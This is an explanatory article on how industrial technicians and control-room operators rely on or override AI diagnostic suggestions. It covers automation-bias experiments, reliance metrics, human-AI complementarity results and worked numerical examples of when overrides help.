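# AI Diagnostic Suggestions for Industrial Technicians and Control-Room Operators: Over-Reliance, Expert Override and the Order in Which Diagnoses Are Shown

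## How machine diagnoses reach technicians and operators

Factories, power stations and process plants use software that checks sensor readings for signs of trouble with machines. The software sends a diagnostic suggestion to a technician or operator, who decides what to do. The suggestion may name a probable fault or only warn that a failure is likely.

A vibrating pump is about the simplest case. An acceleration sensor on the casing records the motion, and software compares the pattern with the pump's normal one. A changed pattern can point to imbalance, misalignment or other mechanical trouble, as *ECNN* (2025), a paper on pump monitoring, explains. Once the vibration passes a set limit, an alert appears on someone's screen. The number of alerts depends heavily on that limit. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) compared two limits on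 the same data. The field engineers' fixed limit of 5.0 millimetres per second flagged nothing, while a limit of 1.64, the 95th percentile of the recorded values, flagged 37 readings. Those 37 readings are not necessarily faults, because a limit at the 95th percentile flags roughly the top 5% of the readings used to calculate it, even if the pump is healthy.

The next step is to suggest a cause for the alert. Plants rely on failure modes and effects analysis, which links each way a part can fail to the sensor readings that go abnormal when it does. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes software that follows those links from an abnormal reading to possible faults and repairs. For the pump, it might report that the pump and motor shafts are probably misaligned. A work order follows, and a technician stops the pump, measures the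 alignment and either corrects it or keeps looking. The benchmark *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests this last step separately by having a language model recommend what the technician should do after a monitoring rule has fired on a known machine. Even when an alert is right, the suggested cause can be wrong, and the technician may then realign a pump whose bearing is failing.

A maintenance technician can test a suggested diagnosis of a pump fault by putting a gauge on the coupling and, if she still doubts it, opening the machine. A wrong diagnosis wastes hours and parts and adds downtime, but she has a fair chance of finding the real cause. A control-room operator sees the same pump as one trend line on a display while the rest of the process is running, and he cannot inspect it himself. He may have minutes to decide whether to cut the flow, start the standby pump or shut the line down, and he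 may never learn whether the suggested cause was the real one.

*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985), an early analysis from the Westinghouse research centre, treats the automatic alarm and the operator as two decision makers in series. The alarm goes off first, and the operator then weighs it with his own reading of the data and confirms or rejects it. In this analysis, the pair can do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending mainly on how readily the alarm goes off, how much other work the operator has and how he divides his attention. An alarm that strongly favours one answer quickly loses its value as evidence, even when its detector is sensitive.

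### Kinds of suggestion in use

The oldest kind of diagnostic system encodes what engineers know. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as loss of flow, and branches down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. A rule-based expert system chains if-then statements, such as "if the vibration peaks at twice the shaft speed and the coupling runs hot, suspect misalignment." In Woods's account, the program controls the questioning, and the user only fetches the data and accepts or overrides the answer. Woods thought this final filtering job was hard and badly supported, because very little was known about how well people spot a wrong answer produced by someone else.

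A risk alert gives less information than a diagnosis. An alert from a model trained on past failures might indicate that a pump has a raised chance of failing in the next fortnight, but the technician still has to decide whether to look, where to look and what would count as a fault. This makes the alert hard to mark as right or wrong. If the technician inspects the pump, finds nothing and closes the ticket, the alert may have been wrong, or the technician may have missed a crack.

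A ranked list of causes (misalignment 60%, imbalance 25%, bearing wear 15%) looks complete but doesn't show which cause to treat as the answer. Woods pointed out that it could be the most likely cause or the one with the worst consequences if nobody acts. A 15% chance of a seized bearing may well be worth investigating first. He also objected that the scores usually justified only the order of the causes, while the displays presented the gaps between scores as meaningful.

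Language-model assistants answer in prose and can take follow-up questions. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) presents them as a way to interpret an abnormal sensor, but cautions that a general model does not inherently understand specialised machines or how their sensors interact. According to the same paper, they currently work best in control rooms as a backup assistant. There is little evidence from users. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that uses the laboratory's own manuals to answer equipment operators' questions, including questions about troubleshooting. Three people rated its answers to six prompts, which provides almost no evidence about whether diagnoses improve.

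A person who receives a diagnosis as prose also has to do more than accept or reject it, because one paragraph can contain a correct cause, a wrong test and an invented part number. In an office-work study, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to staff questions with a language model's drafts beside them. They often appended the model's text to their own correct answer, even where the two conflicted. The maintenance equivalent would be a work order that names two incompatible causes.

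### Reliance, override and the errors on either side

Automation bias means giving an automated suggestion more weight than its reliability warrants instead of looking for and weighing evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion. For example, a technician might replace an undamaged coupling because the system diagnosed misalignment. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a fault because the system did not report it. For example, operators might keep a machine running despite an audibly grinding bearing because there was no alert. Complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, makes omission errors more likely.

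Over-reliance means accepting suggestions that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring suggestions that one should have accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people can rely on advice without trusting it. For example, a technician who distrusts the software may still follow it at the end of a long shift.

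An override is a decision to act against the suggestion, whether or not the person turns out to be right. Every technician and operator formally has this power, but Woods doubted that they always have it in practice, because they are responsible for the outcome and can only accept or reject the suggestion. If the consequences of a mistaken override are too severe, operators stop overriding altogether. Others find grounds to reject every suggestion.

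The number of overrides does not measure how good they are. Suppose a model is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person accepts 7 of its 10 suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the final score can range from 4 to 10. It is 10 if the person rejects the three wrong suggestions, and 4 if all three rejected suggestions were right.

### Who was right before the advice

We can only tell these cases apart if we know what the person thought before seeing the suggestion. The table sorts the cases by whether the person's first diagnosis was right, whether the suggestion was right, and the outcome. The counts are for an invented set of 100 faults.

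| Technician's first diagnosis | Model's suggestion | Faults out of 100 | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Confirmation | Both had it, and the technician abandoned it |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | Technician adopts right advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Technician resists wrong advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Technician finds a third answer | Shared error |

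*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures from the middle rows. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's advice, among those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The measures exclude the two matching rows because, when technician and model give the same answer, nobody can tell which one the final decision relied on.

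Neither measure can be calculated unless the person's own diagnosis was recorded before they saw the advice. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions is not enough, because it doesn't show whether a technician who accepted a correct suggestion needed it or already knew the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes how an analyst can also use the recorded diagnosis to work out how well the best possible combination of the person's and the machine's diagnoses would have done. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workplaces have no such independent first decision, and that people who state one may then stick to it.

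In the example, the technician alone diagnoses 70 of the 100 faults correctly and the model alone diagnoses 80. Someone who always sided with whichever was right would diagnose 92 correctly, because the two are both wrong on only 8.

If the technician sides with the model in 90% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gains on average 19.8 of the 22 faults that only the model diagnosed and keeps 1.2 of the 12 that only she diagnosed. With the 58 they share, that makes 79, which is worse than the model's 80. If she follows the model in a fraction *p* of disagreements, chosen blindly, her expected score is 70 + 10*p*, so she can at best match the model by always following it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no decisions, showing that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot expect to beat a model that does better than chance.

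A second technician sides with the model in 80% of the cases where only the model is right, and in 40% of those where only he is right. He correctly diagnoses 17.6 faults by switching to the model's answer and 7.2 by keeping his own. Including the faults that he and the model both diagnose correctly, his total is 82.8. His relative AI reliance is 0.8 and his relative self-reliance is 0.6, neither of which is close to perfect. He follows the model in 22.4 of the 34 disagreements, while his colleague follows it in 30.6. He diagnoses more faults correctly than she does because his overrides are more often right.

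### When a team beats its better member

The second technician correctly diagnoses 2.8 more faults than the model's 80. He gains 7.2 by replacing wrong suggestions with his own right answers, and loses 4.4 by overriding right suggestions.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove when a person and a model together outperform either alone on decisions with two options. The simplest case assumes that the person never abandons an answer that both share. If the model is more accurate than the person, the team then beats both exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. If the person is more accurate, the same must hold for the model's advice in the cases where the person switches to it. People do sometimes abandon a shared answer, and the general condition counts those cases too. The team beats the model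 if it corrects more of the model's answers than it spoils, and it beats the person if it does the same to the person's initial answers.

The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its suggestions a person can override without doing worse than the model alone. If a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, anyone who overrides more than 40% of its suggestions will be less accurate than the model, even if they catch all its errors, because for every 100 suggestions they reverse more than 20 right answers along with the 20 wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the limit falls to 20%. Both limits follow from bounds that Schoeffer and colleagues derive. Improving on the model is harder still when a fault has many possible causes, since rejecting a wrong cause does not identify the right one.

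How much a technician and a model can gain by working together depends on whether they miss the same faults. If the technician still diagnoses 70% of faults correctly and the model 80%, but the technician also misses every fault the model misses, the team's ceiling drops from 92% to 80% and the technician adds nothing. If they never miss the same fault, the ceiling rises to 100%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how the errors must correlate for a team to gain, and finds that current models often don't meet this condition on real forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people helped only a little.

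Any fixed rule for settling disagreements between a person and an AI, such as going with whoever is more confident, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two, with two exceptions. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no decisions, even when both parties' confidence is calibrated, so that a diagnosis held with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. A confidence of 95% is accurate on average over all cases, but it may be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees. The safe rules are to always defer to the same party, or to let one party decide unless the other is completely certain, which catches only obvious mistakes. Doing more than this safely requires data on where each party tends to be right.

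Real counts are available from medicine, where Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians recorded a judgement, saw advice and then decided. In three of the studies, clinicians who saw the advice did better than either the clinicians or the advice alone. In one of these three, 21 endoscopists judged clips of bowel lesions. The doctors alone were right 77% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 80%. The published counts imply that doctors who were wrong at first accepted correct advice in 77% of cases, and doctors who were right at first rejected incorrect advice in 64%. These rates are close to the second technician's.

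In the other four studies, the software alone outperformed both the clinicians alone and the clinicians working with it. The clinicians using it fell short mostly because they kept their own wrong answers. Radiologists reading knee scans rejected correct advice 238 times and switched to wrong advice 21 times, and the other three studies show the same imbalance. All the clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may partly explain the pattern. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the shortfall a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less willing to correct it, but the counts point to a different cause.

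### What the experiments find on average

The largest body of evidence comes from outside industry. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Humans and AI together did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse by 0.27 on tasks in which people chose from a set of options, as in most diagnosis. It did better by an estimated 0.19 when people produced something open-ended, such as text, though the true difference could be zero.

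For a plant, the more useful result is that the effect of combining people and the model depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the model did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the pool used the same interface for two tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone managed 55% and the combination 69%, which was below the model's own accuracy. On photographs of birds, people alone managed 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the results above, and it suggests that the same software could help an experienced vibration analyst but be less accurate when used by a novice than on its own.

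Later work has not overturned the main finding, but it adds some qualifications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers 420 newer papers on generative AI. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better partner by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human authors checked only small samples. The update leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it applies more to language-model assistants than to fault trees or vibration alarms. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though *AutoAnalysis* treats this as a lead for future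 experiments.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 of them gave participants feedback after each case on whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17. With it, they did better by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could account for the pattern. If the pattern holds, the pump technician is better placed than most of the people in these experiments, because she can open the casing and find out whether the suggestion was right,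 while the operator upstairs finds out only if somebody tells him.

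## Accepting a wrong diagnosis

A technician can accept a wrong diagnosis without relying too much on the software. If she sensibly follows a pump monitor that is right about the cause 95 times in 100, she will still be wrong the other five times. She has over-relied only if she should have rejected the suggestion. To judge that, we need to know what she could have found out and how much time, effort or money it would have taken.

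Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the hours lost by acting on a wrong diagnosis, and *c* the hours the check takes. The check saves time on average when *pqL* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.8 and a wrong repair wastes ten hours, the check prevents an average loss of 0.4 hours, so a technician can sensibly skip it if it takes an hour. If the wrong repair keeps the line down for 100 hours, the same check prevents an average loss of four hours and is worth doing. Because the suggestion is right 19 times out of 20, skipping the check usually does no harm, which makes the habit hard to notice.

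*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon that puts the critical reliability of an aid at roughly 70–75%. Below that, people may do worse with the aid than without it, yet they often keep using it to save effort for other tasks.

Complacency means checking too little. An operator can be complacent for years without accepting a wrong diagnosis if the software never produces one, and an operator who checks everything can still accept one. An operator who starts checking less is not necessarily complacent, because he may have learned which readings matter. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much checking is enough before they can call anyone complacent.

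### Not looking, and looking without seeing

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias together and argued that these problems mostly begin with attention, before the operator weighs the evidence. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention and he leaves one to a reliable aid while he attends to the others. Another explanation of automation bias is that the operator misjudges the evidence, giving contrary evidence in front of him too little weight against the software's answer.

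An operator can miss evidence against a wrong diagnosis in two ways. If he does not open the relevant trend, he never sees the contrary reading. If he opens it but is thinking about something else, he may see the number without comparing it with what the diagnosis implies. This second failure resembles inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how an operator could come to check an aid's diagnoses less and less. Each correct diagnosis raises his trust, so he puts a little less effort into checking. When nothing bad happens, that reinforces the habit, and he checks even less. A failure of the aid has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success.

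The two explanations make different predictions about a person who opened all the relevant readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. He should be able to report the readings that contradicted the software if he misjudged the evidence, but not if his attention lapsed.

### Fault diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied people's acceptance of wrong diagnoses with a simulation called AutoCAMS. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range until something breaks. A valve may leak, block or stick open, or a sensor may fail. A master alarm then comes on, and the participant must choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the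 repair order is wrong, the alarm stays on. The participant must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so there is always other work to do while diagnosing the fault.

An automated aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The readings that could confirm or contradict it stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or history graph, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The click log records what the participant opened before ordering the repair. The researchers compared this log with a predefined list of the checks needed to verify each diagnosis. In the 2012 experiments, the simplest faults required two readings and faults of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest required two readings plus two interventions in the system to tell similar faults apart.

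Participants practised for about four hours before they used the aid in earnest. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. It gave correct diagnoses at first, then a wrong one.

| Experiment | People facing the final wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnoses before it in the test | Followed it | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
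| Bahner and colleagues, 2008 | 23 | 11 | 17 | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 5 or 20 | 11 | 5 |

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found the highest error rate, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. Of the rest, 74% ordered the repair that the aid wrongly suggested. On the first nine faults, while the aid was still right, these participants had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, against 89% for those who later caught the error. Most of them, then, missed the error because they did not check for it.

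The first of the 2012 experiments weakens that explanation. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid and had another 14 work without it. Six faults came up in each 40-minute block. After 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The aided students had also been checking well until then, opening on average 93.5% of the necessary readings. Over time they had opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening the necessary ones, which looks more like learning than carelessness. Yet 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to refute it.

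The log also recorded how long people spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent as long per reading as they had on the earlier faults, when the aid was right.

The aided students were still more accurate overall. They got about 100% of the 18 earlier faults right at the first attempt, while the unaided students averaged 91%. With the fault that the aid misdiagnosed included, the average aided student got about 18.6 of the 19 right and the average unaided student about 17.3. The aid nearly eliminated scattered errors but led many students to make the same one. Whether a plant should accept that trade-off depends on how much harm the shared error would do.

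### An operator who checks everything

An operator can check everything the procedure requires and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Suppose he opens the nitrogen flow, the tank level and the history graph, and the flow is well below normal. The aid has diagnosed a fault that would leave the flow normal, but he confirms the diagnosis anyway. He would look careful in the log, and he is not complacent by the measure used in these experiments. Yet he has over-relied on the aid by any reasonable definition, because he accepted a suggestion that the evidence in front of him contradicted.

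The second experiment tested why people do this. *Misuse of Automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported it first, and the 2012 article covers the same 88 students, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked participants what the aid had suggested, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other.

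Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The fifth knew all the contrary readings but followed the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

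This favours the attention account, though it rests on only five people. The three who reported a standard flow in the recall test may instead have noticed the low reading, accepted the aid's diagnosis anyway and later remembered the flow that the diagnosis implied. The timing data from the previous experiment make that less likely, because people who had noticed a conflict would probably have paused over it. Manzey and colleagues also doubt that the participants misunderstood the readings, because they had practised thoroughly and the data plainly contradicted the aid.

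Some of these errors may have had nothing to do with the aid. In the first experiment, one of the 14 unaided students also got the critical fault wrong. At that rate, about three of the 42 aided students would have got it wrong without the aid, so automation bias probably doesn't explain all 18 errors.

In one version of the hard case, the operator is right to discount what he sees because he has good reason to believe that the flow meter is broken and the diagnosis is correct. If he can explain that reason, and the meter has a record of failing, accepting the diagnosis may be reasonable even though it turns out to be wrong. No participant in these experiments is known to have reasoned this way.

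### How much of the job the aid does

The three aids in the first 2012 experiment gave the same diagnoses. One only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the participant confirmed.

The most automated aid gave the best routine performance. Students using it issued the correct repair order after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for the other two aids. They saved part of this time by checking less. For the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions needed to tell one diagnosis from another. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who never had to act on the system after a diagnosis stopped acting on it beforehand too. These students also lost some manual skill. When the aid was withdrawn in the last block, they kept the oxygen level in range slightly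 less well than they had at the start, while students who had used either of the less automated aids did better than they had at the start.

Six of the 14 people whose aid only named the fault followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 who also got a list of actions and five of the 14 with full automation. These numbers did not differ reliably, but with only 14 people per group, the study could have missed quite a large difference. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the degree of automation doesn't matter.

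Other experiments, summarised in the same article, did find a difference. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for in-flight icing that either identified where the ice was or also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but when the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same in a simulated command-and-control task. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), who used the spacecraft simulation, found that people checked more with the most automated aid. However, their version gave people a fixed interval to veto the repair, so they had nothing to gain by confirming quickly. This suggests that people check more when a quick answer saves them no time, which may be a more useful lesson than the one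 about automation.

### Experience with failures

The second 2012 experiment tested whether people become more careless after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. It also varied whether the aid had already given one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 participants used the most automated version of the aid, with 22 in each of the four groups.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
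|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of correct diagnoses had no reliable effect, and among people who had never seen the aid fail, the difference was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Seeing an earlier failure did make people less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 people who had seen one followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is only seven people, but in the longer sessions those who had seen an early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others).

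Their stated trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high even as trust came back. A plant that surveys its operators about their trust in a monitoring system will therefore learn little about how carefully they check it. These sessions lasted about two hours, so they don't show whether one bad diagnosis would still make an operator check more carefully a year later.

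The kind of failure people have experienced seems to matter a great deal. In the 2008 experiment, half the participants trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the other half were only warned that it might fail. During the test, those who had experienced missed faults looked at more data while no alarm was on (19.1 clicks a minute against 14.4). When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second missed fault, when the warned group had also experienced a miss, the rates were 18% and 22%.

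None of this carried over to wrong diagnoses. The two groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally little and followed the false one about equally often. Bahner and colleagues add that in an earlier experiment by the same research group, false diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn that one function is unreliable without doubting the rest of the software. In some ways that is good judgement, but it means that training has to include both wrong diagnoses and faults the aid fails to report to protect against both.

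Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The later result weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Experiencing a false diagnosis cut the number of errors from nine to two, but two people still made an error.

### Would it help to tell people to check more?

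The researchers had already explicitly told participants to check the diagnoses before the test began. Across the three experiments, 46 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and about 20 of them had opened all the information they needed to check it. A stronger instruction to check could have helped at most the other 26 or so. In the earlier formula, more frequent checks do little good if *q*, the chance that a check reveals the error, is low because the operator is not paying attention.

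People also follow the instruction less when it takes more effort. In the first 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for those that required interventions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised, non-industrial experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Putting the two or three decisive readings next to the diagnosis would probably help more than another reminder. A plant could also ask operators to enter the value they have just read, or to say what it should be if the diagnosis is right. That would at least make it hard to look at a reading without taking it in, although none of these experiments tried it.

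### Students, and failures staged once

These results may not apply to plant operators, because the participants were engineering students who were paid €40 or €70 and faced a planted failure. Operators know their equipment far better and have much more to lose. Manzey and colleagues concede that the setting limits what their results can show, mainly because habits that take months or years to form at work had only a few hours to form in the laboratory. They do not know whether this makes the measured effects too large or too small.

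In most of these tests, each person faced only one wrong diagnosis, usually the first they had seen from the aid. The 43% in the first 2012 experiment is therefore the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis the first time the aid failed. It does not measure the share of wrong diagnoses that an experienced operator accepts, since a single earlier failure brought the rate down to about 5% in the next experiment.

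Recent work outside industry gives the objection some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, domain experts did tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found bias used paid online workers on subjects in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others paired experts with realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey attributes the difference to many participants elsewhere having no incentive to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but many of the Berlin students missed the error even though they did review the advice.

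Experience may explain only part of the difference between populations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that less experienced physicians in a 2005 experiment were more likely to revise a diagnosis when the software disagreed, but calls the wider evidence on inexperience, workload and trust inconclusive. *What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task and found that they followed incorrect AI advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, respectively. Because two groups can differ by more than a factor of two on the same task, a percentage measured among students in a simulated spacecraft should not be applied directly to refinery operators.

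The closest test with professional operators comes from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the "lumberjack" model with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator. In this model, more automation improves routine work but makes performance fall further when the automation fails, as taller trees fall harder. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and their handling of failures did not get worse.

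The fault in that study was a failed plant valve, and the software that guided the crews kept working, so the result is less reassuring for operators than it looks. This is the main criticism that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) make in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They point out that better support may well help a crew manage a plant fault as long as the support itself is sound. They also object that there were only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the model. Two of the four critics, Onnasch and Manzey, had run the student experiments, so they had a stake in the argument. Their main point still holds, because the study could not show how often crews would accept a wrong diagnosis when they never received one.

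## Rejecting a diagnosis: expert override and under-reliance

The Berlin students who caught the aid's error did so by rejecting its diagnosis, but a technician who rejects a correct diagnosis loses good advice. She can't tell at the time whether the diagnosis is correct, so a plant can only judge its overrides by looking at many of them together.

Overrides improve diagnosis only if people are right more often than the model on the cases they override. Suppose a plant reviews 40 overrides after repairs have revealed the true faults, and finds that the model was right on 24, the technician on 12 and neither on four. The overrides corrected 12 wrong suggestions but replaced 24 correct ones with wrong diagnoses, so the plant ended up with 12 fewer correct diagnoses than if its technicians had accepted all 40 suggestions.

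Even technicians who are good at spotting the model's mistakes can produce this result. Suppose the 40 overrides came from 400 suggestions, 360 of which were right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technician accepted | 336 | 24 |
| Technician overrode | 24 | 16 (technician right on 12) |

The technicians rejected 40% of the wrong suggestions and less than 7% of the right ones, so they were clearly not guessing. They still finished with 348 correct diagnoses (87%), against 360 (90%) for the model alone. Right suggestions were nine times as common as wrong ones, so the technicians lost more correct diagnoses by rejecting a small share of them than they gained by catching errors. Twelve true accounts of technicians correcting the model would therefore not show that overrides helped the plant overall.

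This count gives every diagnosis equal weight, but diagnoses are rarely equally important. If each rescue prevents a needless ten-hour gearbox strip-down and each lost diagnosis adds two hours of searching, the 40 overrides save 120 hours and waste 48. Because there are twice as many losses as rescues, overriding is worthwhile only if the benefit of the average rescue is more than twice the harm of the average loss.

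Evidence from outside industry suggests that many professionals do worse than an algorithm when they override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found this for 90% of the judges they studied in a pretrial bail court. For the other judges, about one in ten, overriding the algorithm did no harm or helped. If technicians vary as much, a plant that banned overrides would gain on average but lose the judgement of its best technicians.

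### Good and bad grounds for an override

The best reason to override a model is a relevant fact missing from its input. Software that monitors vibration and temperature can't detect the smell of burnt insulation. It may also have no record that a fitter replaced the bearing yesterday, or that one thermocouple has read ten degrees high since the winter. A technician who knows such facts can be right to overrule a model that is far more accurate than she is on average.

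The more accurate the model, the stronger the evidence a technician needs to reject its suggestion. If its suggestions are right 80% of the time, the odds in favour of each one are 4 to 1. Suppose the technician notices something that turns up six times as often when the suggestion is wrong as when it is right. The odds become 4 to 6, so the suggestion has a 40% chance of being right. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same clue only lowers that chance to 76%.

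At 40%, the suggestion may still be the best single guess. If two other causes share the remaining 60% equally, each has a 30% chance, and a technician who switches to one of them will be wrong more often than one who keeps the model's answer. The clue gives her good reason to run another test before she repairs anything, but not enough reason to commit to her own diagnosis yet.

A technician who knows that a sensor is faulty can discount a diagnosis based on it, but she has no evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. If a faulty thermocouple triggered an overheating alert on a pump, she still needs another reading to find out whether the pump is cool. A recent repair can also mislead her. A new bearing is unlikely to have worn out, but a fitter may have installed it badly.

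Unfounded overrides can feel as well informed as sound ones. Allen and Choudhury note in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experts sometimes wrongly believe they have important information that the algorithm left out. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showing that people struggle to recognise how much their private information is worth. A technician who reads the model's vibration plot differently has a second opinion but no new evidence. A plant could ask everyone who overrides a diagnosis to write down any relevant information the software didn't have. This would help separate informed overrides from unfounded ones, which would be particularly useful if the plant later uses them to retrain the model.

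### Why most alerts can be false

Ignoring a risk alert is also an override, and it is often reasonable. When failures are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alerts. Suppose software watches 20 machines for 50 weeks, which makes 1,000 machine-weeks, and a failure is coming in 10 of them. The software detects 90% of coming failures and gives a false alert in 5% of healthy weeks. That produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so about 15% of alerts are true.

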